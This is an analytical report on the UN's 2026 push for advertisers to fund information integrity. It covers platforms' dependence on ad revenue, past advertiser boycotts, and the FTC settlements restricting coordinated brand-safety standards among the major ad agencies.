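The UN presented its case to the advertising industry at the Cannes Lions festival in June 2026. Cannes Lions' *A Sense of Impending Doomscrolling* (2026) lists a 30-minute session on 22 June, hosted by the Conscious Advertising Network. The speakers included Charlotte Scaddan of the UN and Ian Russell, who chairs the Molly Rose Foundation.

Scaddan called misinformation "a terrible virus" and said advertisers could use their creativity and budgets against it, according to Manifest Media's *Misinformation is a terrible virus* (2026). MediaPost's *Manifest Destiny Vs. A Coalition Of The Willing* (2026) quotes Scaddan calling AI "a moment of opportunity" to avoid repeating the mistakes of a few years ago. Rupen Desai, Una Terra's marketing chief, was more direct and told marketers to change where they spend their money. Manifest Media's account does not mention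 3R. The omission is understandable because five people shared half an hour, but with so many marketers at the festival, it would have been a good place to recruit companies for a trial.

In September the UN co-hosted an Information Integrity Solutions Dialogue in New York with Brazil, UNESCO and the UN Development Programme, during the General Assembly's high-level week. Global Issues' *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (2026) reports that speakers highlighted work with advertisers to reduce accidental funding of harmful content. Melissa Fleming, the UN's head of global communications, said a handful of companies still put engagement and profit above the public interest.

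The most practical result was a plan for a Global Information Integrity Exchange, where researchers, officials and other practitioners will share research, tools and training materials. If companies used the exchange to report their experience with 3R, including their failures, the UN could begin to find out whether the method works.

### The Belém Declaration and the climate charter

The UN's work with advertisers has gone furthest on climate change. In the Belém Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change, governments commit to promoting accurate climate information in line with human rights law, including freedom of expression. According to the text published by COP30, they also promise to support diverse media through policies that include advertising transparency. The governments also ask companies to advertise transparently and responsibly.

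Ten countries had endorsed it at its launch on 12 November 2025, according to Environment Africa Magazine's *COP 30* (2025). The 2026 brief's figure of more than 20 initial signatories must therefore include countries that joined afterwards. A year later, 29 countries and the European Union had endorsed it, according to IANS's *COP31* (2026). Those 29 countries are about 15 per cent of the UN's members and nearly three times the number at the launch.

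Funding has been harder to obtain than signatures for the declaration. The climate initiative behind it runs a fund for research and communication projects. The fund began with $1 million from Brazil and received 447 proposals from nearly 100 countries. An equal split would have given each proposal about $2,200. Germany committed another €2 million at COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026.

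Advertisers got their own document at the same conference. The Conscious Advertising Network and Climate Action Against Disinformation launched the Charter for Climate Information Integrity in Advertising, with the support of the initiative, which Brazil, the UN and UNESCO lead together. The UN had announced it in April under another name, the Charter for Accountable Climate Advertising. The Media Leader's *UN-backed charter seeks to help brands stop funding climate disinformation* (2026) describes it as a direct response to the Belém Declaration and says it recommends six actions. Its demands, as reported by IANS, include:

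- transparency across the advertising supply chain, so that advertisers can see where their ads appear, with protection for users' privacy;
- verification of every advertiser on digital platforms;
- action on greenwashing, which means making a company or product look greener than it is;
- public disclosure by advertising businesses of their relationships with fossil fuel companies.

The first two would be useful well beyond climate change, while the other two are more specific to it. Disclosing that an agency works for an oil company would reveal a possible conflict of interest, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had misled the public, because the agency's ads may still be accurate.

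The advertising charter was one of two documents launched that day. Global Issues' *COP31* (2026) reports that the other, a set of priorities for AI and climate information, aims to help people get credible climate information from AI. The priorities call for AI companies to assess how their systems affect climate information, publish the results, and disclose their energy use and carbon, water and land footprints. AI companies can assess these effects on climate information better than advertisers can, because they can test their own models and see the responses users get.

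IANS names no company that has signed the advertising charter. Signing takes little effort, so the number of companies that then publish where their ads ran would be a much better measure of whether the charter has changed anything than the number that sign.

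## Whether advertisers can change what platforms do

Google and Meta depend on advertisers as a group but hardly at all on any one of them. The UN's plan would therefore work best if many brands acted together. But in the United States, competition law makes some kinds of joint action risky.

### How much platforms need advertisers

Meta (2026) reported total revenue of $201 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, or 97.6 per cent, came from advertising. The United Nations' figure of $162.6 billion is about $38 billion below that total. The closest number in Meta's accounts is $162.4 billion, its 2024 revenue excluding its virtual-reality division. The error barely weakens the argument, because Meta got nearly all its money from ads in both years.

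Google's parent company, Alphabet, is slowly becoming less dependent on ads. Ads brought in $294.7 billion in 2025, or 73 per cent of its revenue, down from 77 per cent in 2023. Only about a tenth of that ad revenue came from other companies' websites and apps, where content farms make their money. The rest came from Google's own services, mainly search.

No customer accounts for more than a tenth of Alphabet's revenue, and most brands account for a tiny fraction of that. A company that spent $500 million a year on Meta's platforms would account for 0.25 per cent of Meta's ad revenue, or less than one day's worth. If the company left, Meta would lose less than that, because the next-highest bidders would buy the ad space. If they paid 90 per cent as much, Meta would lose $50 million a year, or a little over two hours of ad sales.

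Even the biggest brands acting together may have little financial leverage over a platform. The ad-tracking firm Pathmatics estimated that Facebook's 100 largest advertisers spent $4.2 billion there in 2019, about 6 per cent of its ad revenue. If the share was still 6 per cent in 2025, losing all 100 for the whole year would have cost Meta $11.8 billion, a third of that year's growth in its ad revenue.

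Recent prices also suggest that advertisers are in a weak position, because a company has little reason to accept new conditions from customers who are buying more at higher prices. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Meta showed 10 per cent more ads than a year earlier and charged 14 per cent more for each.

Media agencies have far more buying power than individual brands. The six largest agency groups handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that advertisers spent on US media in 2023, according to PPC Land's *FTC sues WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over brand safety collusion* (2026). If those six agreed to demand the same safeguards, a platform would have to take the demand seriously. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, accused them of making such an agreement.

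The United Nations also points to shareholder resolutions on platform accountability, which it says are gaining support. These resolutions can embarrass a company. But Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders have a majority at Alphabet, so no resolution can pass at either company without their support.

#### AI companies

Advertisers probably have less influence over companies that earn most of their revenue from subscriptions and sales to businesses. Anthropic sells no ads, so advertisers have no spending to withhold from it. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, before it sold any ads. If its other revenue had not fallen by December 2026, its annualised ad revenue of $3 billion that month was at most 13 per cent of the total.

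The UN may still be right that this is a good time to ask. OpenAI is building its ad business now and hasn't settled what it will sell or report to advertisers. A condition that is easy to build in now might be expensive to add in five years. Well-known brands may also matter more to OpenAI now than their spending suggests, since other advertisers may follow them. But OpenAI already has more than 100,000 advertisers, so losing a few that insist on seeing the answers beside their ads would probably do it little harm.

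### What boycotts have achieved

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook as part of Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign by civil rights groups that wanted it to remove more hate speech and misinformation. Facebook's ad revenue grew by about 10 per cent in the first three weeks of that month, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Its total revenue for July to September was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier.

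Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, since the pandemic was pushing shops and their advertising online. But any loss was too small to show in the accounts.

Facebook made some concessions. It agreed to an audit of its brand-safety controls, began labelling posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, and created a senior civil rights role. The boycott was probably one of several reasons for these changes, because Facebook was already under pressure from its own civil rights audit and the coming US election. After meeting Zuckerberg, the organisers said Facebook had not met their main demands.

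Hill (2025), in *Stop hate for profit*, compared the boycott with a quieter industry effort, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body for large brands, set up GARM in 2019 to work with agencies and platforms on harmful content. In September 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to adopt GARM's common definitions of such content. The platforms could accept these definitions more easily than the boycott's demands because they could use them to keep ads away from a post without removing the post.

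YouTube had responded similarly in 2017, when large brands left after newspapers found their ads on extremist videos. It stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 views in total. The videos could stay up, and small creators who had done nothing wrong lost income.

X lost much more money than Facebook did. In 2021, when it was still Twitter, ads brought in about $4.5 billion, 89 per cent of its revenue. Many large brands left after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and cut its moderation staff. More left in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic claim and the progressive watchdog Media Matters reported that big companies' ads had appeared beside antisemitic posts. The press estimated X's 2023 ad revenue at around $2.5 billion, more than 40 per cent less than in 2021.

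Musk did not restore the old moderation. He publicly insulted departing advertisers, and X later sued some of them. PPC Land reports that X has since used its Grok AI model to score posts for brand safety, to win back an estimated $1.18 billion in lost ad revenue. Some of the brands have returned. X's case suggests that advertisers have leverage over a platform that depends on ads only if its owner cares enough about the money. Musk was rich enough to bear the loss and had other reasons for owning the platform.

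In all three cases, advertisers had more success changing where their ads appeared than changing what people saw. A platform can satisfy a brand by moving its ad from an extremist video to a cooking video, while still recommending the extremist video to users. This protects the brand and may reduce the extremist's income, but it does little for the public.

Advertisers have had their clearest success on the open web. The large companies in the ANA's benchmark were able to almost stop buying from made-for-advertising sites without losing customers, because the same people visit other websites. A shoe company that leaves Instagram can't reach its customers elsewhere as easily.

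### Would the safeguards pay for themselves?

Advertisers would not need a boycott if safeguards earned them more money than the safeguards cost. The United Nations claims a double-digit gain from transparency, based on one source, Ebiquity's *Media Transparency Report 2025*.

That report seems to concern a different kind of transparency. According to its web address, it covers media agencies' "MSAs", or master services agreements, the contracts between advertisers and their agencies. These contracts settle matters such as fees, audit rights and who keeps the rebates that media owners pay to agencies. If the shoe company found that $10,000 of its $100,000 budget was going to hidden rebates, it could spend that money on ads and buy 11 per cent more than it had with the $90,000 that reached the media. It would gain this whether its ads ran beside accurate articles or false ones.

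Ebiquity was also one of five firms that produced *Profit Ability 2* for the television marketing body Thinkbox. The other four, which belonged to the advertising group WPP, buy both social media and television ads for their clients, so they had less reason than Thinkbox to favor television. The study covered 141 brands and £1.8 billion of spending, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing.

Even so, it compared types of media, not reliable and unreliable content. It found that returns decline when companies spend heavily on social media, which economists would expect of most advertising. Suppose a company's first $1 million on social media brings in $3 million of profit and its second brings in $1.5 million, because the ads have already reached the most likely buyers. The company should consider moving part of the second million to television if it would earn more there, even if every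 post on the social media platform were true.

The United Nations takes its figure for the cost of major protests, 1.5 per cent of GDP, from a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Social Unrest*. The paper's summary gives a loss of about 1 per cent six quarters after a major episode, so 1.5 per cent looks too high as a general figure. The brief does report the paper's finding that strong institutions reduced the damage.

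#### Why one brand may wait for the others

Fewer riots and a more trusted internet would help every company, including those that did nothing to help. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Suppose 1,000 brands could each spend $100,000 on safeguards, and each brand's spending produced $1 million in benefits spread evenly across all of them. A brand acting alone would get back only $1,000 of its $100,000, although each brand would receive $1 million if they all took part.

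| | Cost to one brand | Benefit to that brand | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone | $100,000 | $1,000 | Loses $99,000 |
| All 1,000 act | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | Gains $900,000 |
| The other 999 act and it does not | $0 | $999,000 | Gains $999,000 |

All brands would be much better off if they all acted, but each one does better by leaving the work to the others. So information integrity could be "essential for commercial success", as the brief states, for advertisers as a group, while an individual advertiser still has no financial reason to pay for it.

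The problem does not apply to safeguards whose benefits go to the buyer. A company that stops paying for ads nobody can see keeps the savings. This helps explain why advertisers dropped made-for-advertising sites so quickly, and suggests the UN should expect more progress on reducing fraud and waste than on improving public debate. To get the shared benefits, brands need a way to ensure others do their part, such as a common standard.

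### The FTC's case against the agencies

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from deciding alone where to advertise. The FTC alleged that the big agencies had unreasonably restrained trade by agreeing on a common standard.

On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu and announced settlements with all three. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, the six largest agency groups formed a joint body in April 2018 within their US trade association, the 4As. An executive at the association said that on safety, agencies "have to put competition aside". In September 2018 the six groups issued a Brand Safety Floor, a list of content they would treat as unfit for any advertising.

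All six joined GARM the next year, and it spread their standards through the industry. In June 2022 GARM added misinformation to the floor. The FTC says GARM's leader had suggested wording the definition to cover "willfully misleading" content, with the conservative website Breitbart as an example. The complaint also includes an email in which the leader quoted the film *Fight Club* to tell the agencies not to talk about what they were doing.

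The FTC alleges harm to advertisers as well as conservative publishers. Agencies normally compete for clients, partly by offering better or cheaper ways to avoid bad sites. If they all apply the same minimum standard, a shoe company can't switch to an agency that excludes fewer sites and would reach more runners for the same money. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agreement had deprived advertisers of "differentiated brand-safety standards".

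The industry's own statements offer some support for this. In 2021 the head of the 4As told advertisers that they were narrowing their reach and hurting publishers and journalists. The law also makes it hard for competitors to defend an agreement by arguing that it was for the public good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe.

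The agencies would have had a reasonable defence. A floor leaves companies free to compete above it, and common definitions can improve a market by letting buyers compare platforms' safety figures. GARM was also a project of the advertisers' own federation, so many of the supposed victims had asked for the standard. According to the complaint, conservative publishers' ad sales fell dramatically as GARM developed its misinformation category, but the timing alone does not show that the category caused the fall.

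The settlements ended the case before a trial could test these arguments. One FTC commissioner voted to sue and the other recused himself. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* had already criticised the FTC's approach to an earlier deal, arguing that it ignored the more likely harms of letting two of the largest US ad agency groups merge.

### What WPP may and may not do

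The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) is a settlement covering WPP's media-buying business in the United States. It lasts ten years, despite the word "permanent" in its title. WPP neither admits nor denies the allegations, and the order is not evidence that the company broke the law.

The order bars WPP from choosing between publishers for its clients on three grounds, which it calls "Covered Bases": political or ideological viewpoints, journalistic standards set by a third party, and commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. The first includes judgements about the truth of news reporting or other politically contested facts, such as calling something "misinformation". Fraudulent content is not covered.

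| What WPP might do in the United States | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Agree with a rival agency to limit ad buying from a news publisher because of its news or political commentary | No |
| Apply its own list of "misinformation" sites to clients' campaigns | No |
| Apply a client's list of such sites at that client's express direction | Yes |
| Offer that client's list to another client | No |
| Discuss with a client how to direct that client's spending | Yes |
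| Exclude sites for fraudulent content | Yes |
| Exclude sites for bot traffic or too many ads | Yes, since neither is a Covered Basis |

The shoe company can therefore still keep its ads off any site it chooses, for any reason. But it has to tell WPP to do so, and WPP can't use the same list to protect a hat company. A multinational with its own media team will find this easy, but a smaller client that used to rely on its agency's judgement may not know it needs to ask.

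It is harder to tell how the order applies to AI content farms. WPP could exclude a recipe site because it reloads its ads every few seconds, or a site that impersonates a newspaper because that is fraudulent. But if a machine-written site has real visitors and publishes the political rumours they like under its own name, WPP might be unable to exclude it without judging contested facts or applying someone else's journalistic standards. The order does not define "fraudulent content", so WPP's lawyers will probably advise caution in such cases.

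WPP must also report to the FTC every year for five years. The reports must include how many times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested because of political ideology. They do not have to name the clients, but a company that fears a political fight may still be less willing to have such a list if it knows the government is counting them.

The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to Dentsu US, Inc* (2026) imposes the same prohibitions on Dentsu. The court approved both orders and a third for Publicis. Havas, another of the six, accepted a similar order by the end of June, and FTC (2026) says the court has approved that one too.

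The other two groups, Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG), had settled earlier to get permission to merge. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, noted that they were the third- and fourth-largest media buyers and said that their merger would increase concentration. The FTC allowed the merger on the condition that the combined company did not coordinate with other agencies to direct advertising on political grounds. All six of the original groups are now under FTC orders, so the companies with the most buying power are also the most restricted in using it together.

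The United Nations published its brief two weeks after the FTC sued, but the brief does not discuss the case. The UN tells advertisers that information integrity is changing from a voluntary matter to a compliance requirement, and that acting early will reduce their legal risk. That may be good advice in Europe, but in the United States an agency that followed it by blocking misinformation sites for all its clients would now risk contempt of court.

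### Why X lost its case

X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several brands in August 2024, claiming they had illegally agreed to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. GARM closed three days later. The federation had little choice, since even a weak lawsuit can be too expensive for a small organisation to fight.

On 26 March 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit because X had not shown an antitrust injury. A private company that sues under US competition law must show that a loss of competition harmed it, and losing money because customers left is not enough. If 20 brands stop buying from X and spend the money on Instagram and YouTube, X is worse off, but platforms are still competing for the brands' business.

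The FTC sued the agencies 20 days later on a different legal theory. Its case focused on competition between agencies for clients, while X had complained about its own customers. The FTC also enforces the law for the public and does not have to show that it was injured. So although X lost and the agencies settled with the FTC, neither outcome proves who was right in the other case.

The ruling is reassuring for brands, but organising a boycott still carries legal risk. Another plaintiff might be able to show the harm to competition that X could not. Even a brand that won would have to pay its lawyers for more than a year first, as the defendants in X's case did.

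### Free speech on both sides

Ferguson argues that the agencies damaged free expression as well as competition. According to the FTC, their collusion "distorted the marketplace of ideas" by taking money away from disfavoured views. This argument has some merit, because a news site can't easily survive if companies that handle half the country's advertising treat it as unfit for ads, and people make mistakes about what is false. The UN includes pluralism in its definition of information integrity, so it should worry about a shared blacklist too.

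The First Amendment limits what the government may do to speech but not what private companies choose to fund, which creates a constitutional difficulty. TechFreedom (2025), a US think tank, told the FTC that the Omnicom order would cross a "constitutional Rubicon". It argued that the FTC's power over advertising concerns commercial speech, which proposes a sale, whereas the order dealt with political and ideological judgements.

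The US Supreme Court has treated boycotts differently according to their purpose. In 1982 it protected a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi by Black residents demanding equal rights. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had refused to take court-appointed cases until the government paid them more. An advertising boycott can fall between the two, because a brand may want less hatred online and also fear losing customers. Companies that say they are boycotting to protect sales may weaken their claim that the boycott is a political protest. The UN's commercial argument could therefore make its moral argument harder to defend in court.

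#### NewsGuard and Media Matters

The FTC also investigated organisations that advise advertisers or report on where their ads appear. The ad agencies had discussed using NewsGuard's ratings of news sites. PPC Land quotes IPG telling its rivals in 2022 that it was using NewsGuard to avoid sites with a failing score. These discussions gave the FTC a reason to question NewsGuard.

NewsGuard (2026) says in its lawsuit that the FTC demanded every document NewsGuard had created or received since its founding in 2018, including reporters' notes and subscriber lists. NewsGuard calls the investigation a pretext for punishing its journalism. It also objects to the Omnicom merger condition, which, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026), effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings.

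The FTC (2026) denied that it was retaliating and said NewsGuard had to show, among other things, that the demand would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. By then, FTC staff had accepted most of NewsGuard's earlier answers and were pursuing only five of their requests. However, the FTC was ruling on an objection to its own demand, and it withdrew the demand in April 2026, a month after rejecting the objection. NewsGuard kept fighting the merger condition and argued its appeal on 6 October. Its lawyer told the judges that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

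A trial judge blocked the FTC's demand for Media Matters' records after finding that the group would probably succeed in showing that the demand was retaliation for its report on X. In October 2025, the appeals court declined to suspend that decision, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

An FTC lawyer told the appeal hearing that the agency was conducting "a serious investigation into collusive conduct" and that Media Matters could not show retaliation was the agency's only motive. The lawyer also argued that the group had brought some of the harm on itself, because the demand was confidential until the group went to court. One judge was sceptical, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026).

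An investigation can have both legitimate and retaliatory purposes. The agencies' emails raise a real competition question, but the FTC could have pursued it without collecting a news organisation's notes. These disputes matter even to advertisers that never receive a demand, because a brand that wants to avoid false content needs someone to find it, and fewer people will do that work if it may lead to years of legal bills.

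### What a brand can still do alone

A brand can by itself do much of what the UN asks. The table sorts the main requests by how far one company could get acting alone.

| Request in the brief | Acting alone | With others |
|---|---|---|
| Records of ads on the open web | Often possible, since most advertisers in the ANA's programme that asked for their logs got them | A common format would make records easier to compare |
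| Exclude made-for-advertising and other unreliable sites | Possible, with an express instruction to the agency | A shared blacklist is legally risky |
| A decision trail for AI buying agents | Possible if at least one supplier offers it | A common format would help here too |
| Object-level records from Google and Meta | Unlikely | Needs many buyers or a law |
| Snapshots of the AI answers beside ads | Unlikely, since OpenAI has no plans to report even the prompts | Needs many buyers or a law |
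| Funds for journalism | Possible | Would raise more money |
| Support for new laws | Possible | Much stronger |

Requests are easiest when the brand has a choice of suppliers. It can switch buying agents, but only Meta can sell it ads on Instagram. Unfortunately, most of the money goes to closed platforms such as Instagram.

Brands that want to act together could reduce their legal risk by agreeing on information, such as what a purchase record should contain, and letting each company decide where to spend. A standard for purchase records does not favour one publisher over another. With the same kind of records, the shoe company might leave a site and the hat company might stay. An agreement that both will leave, or that both will stop buying from any platform that refuses to supply the records, looks much more like the conduct that the FTC and X complained about.

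Joint lobbying carries even less legal risk. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that join together to ask for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. A thousand brands could therefore campaign openly for Congress to make Meta release object-level records, even though they could be sued for agreeing to boycott the company.

They might also get more that way, since the threat of fines in Taiwan moved Meta further than the 2020 boycott did.
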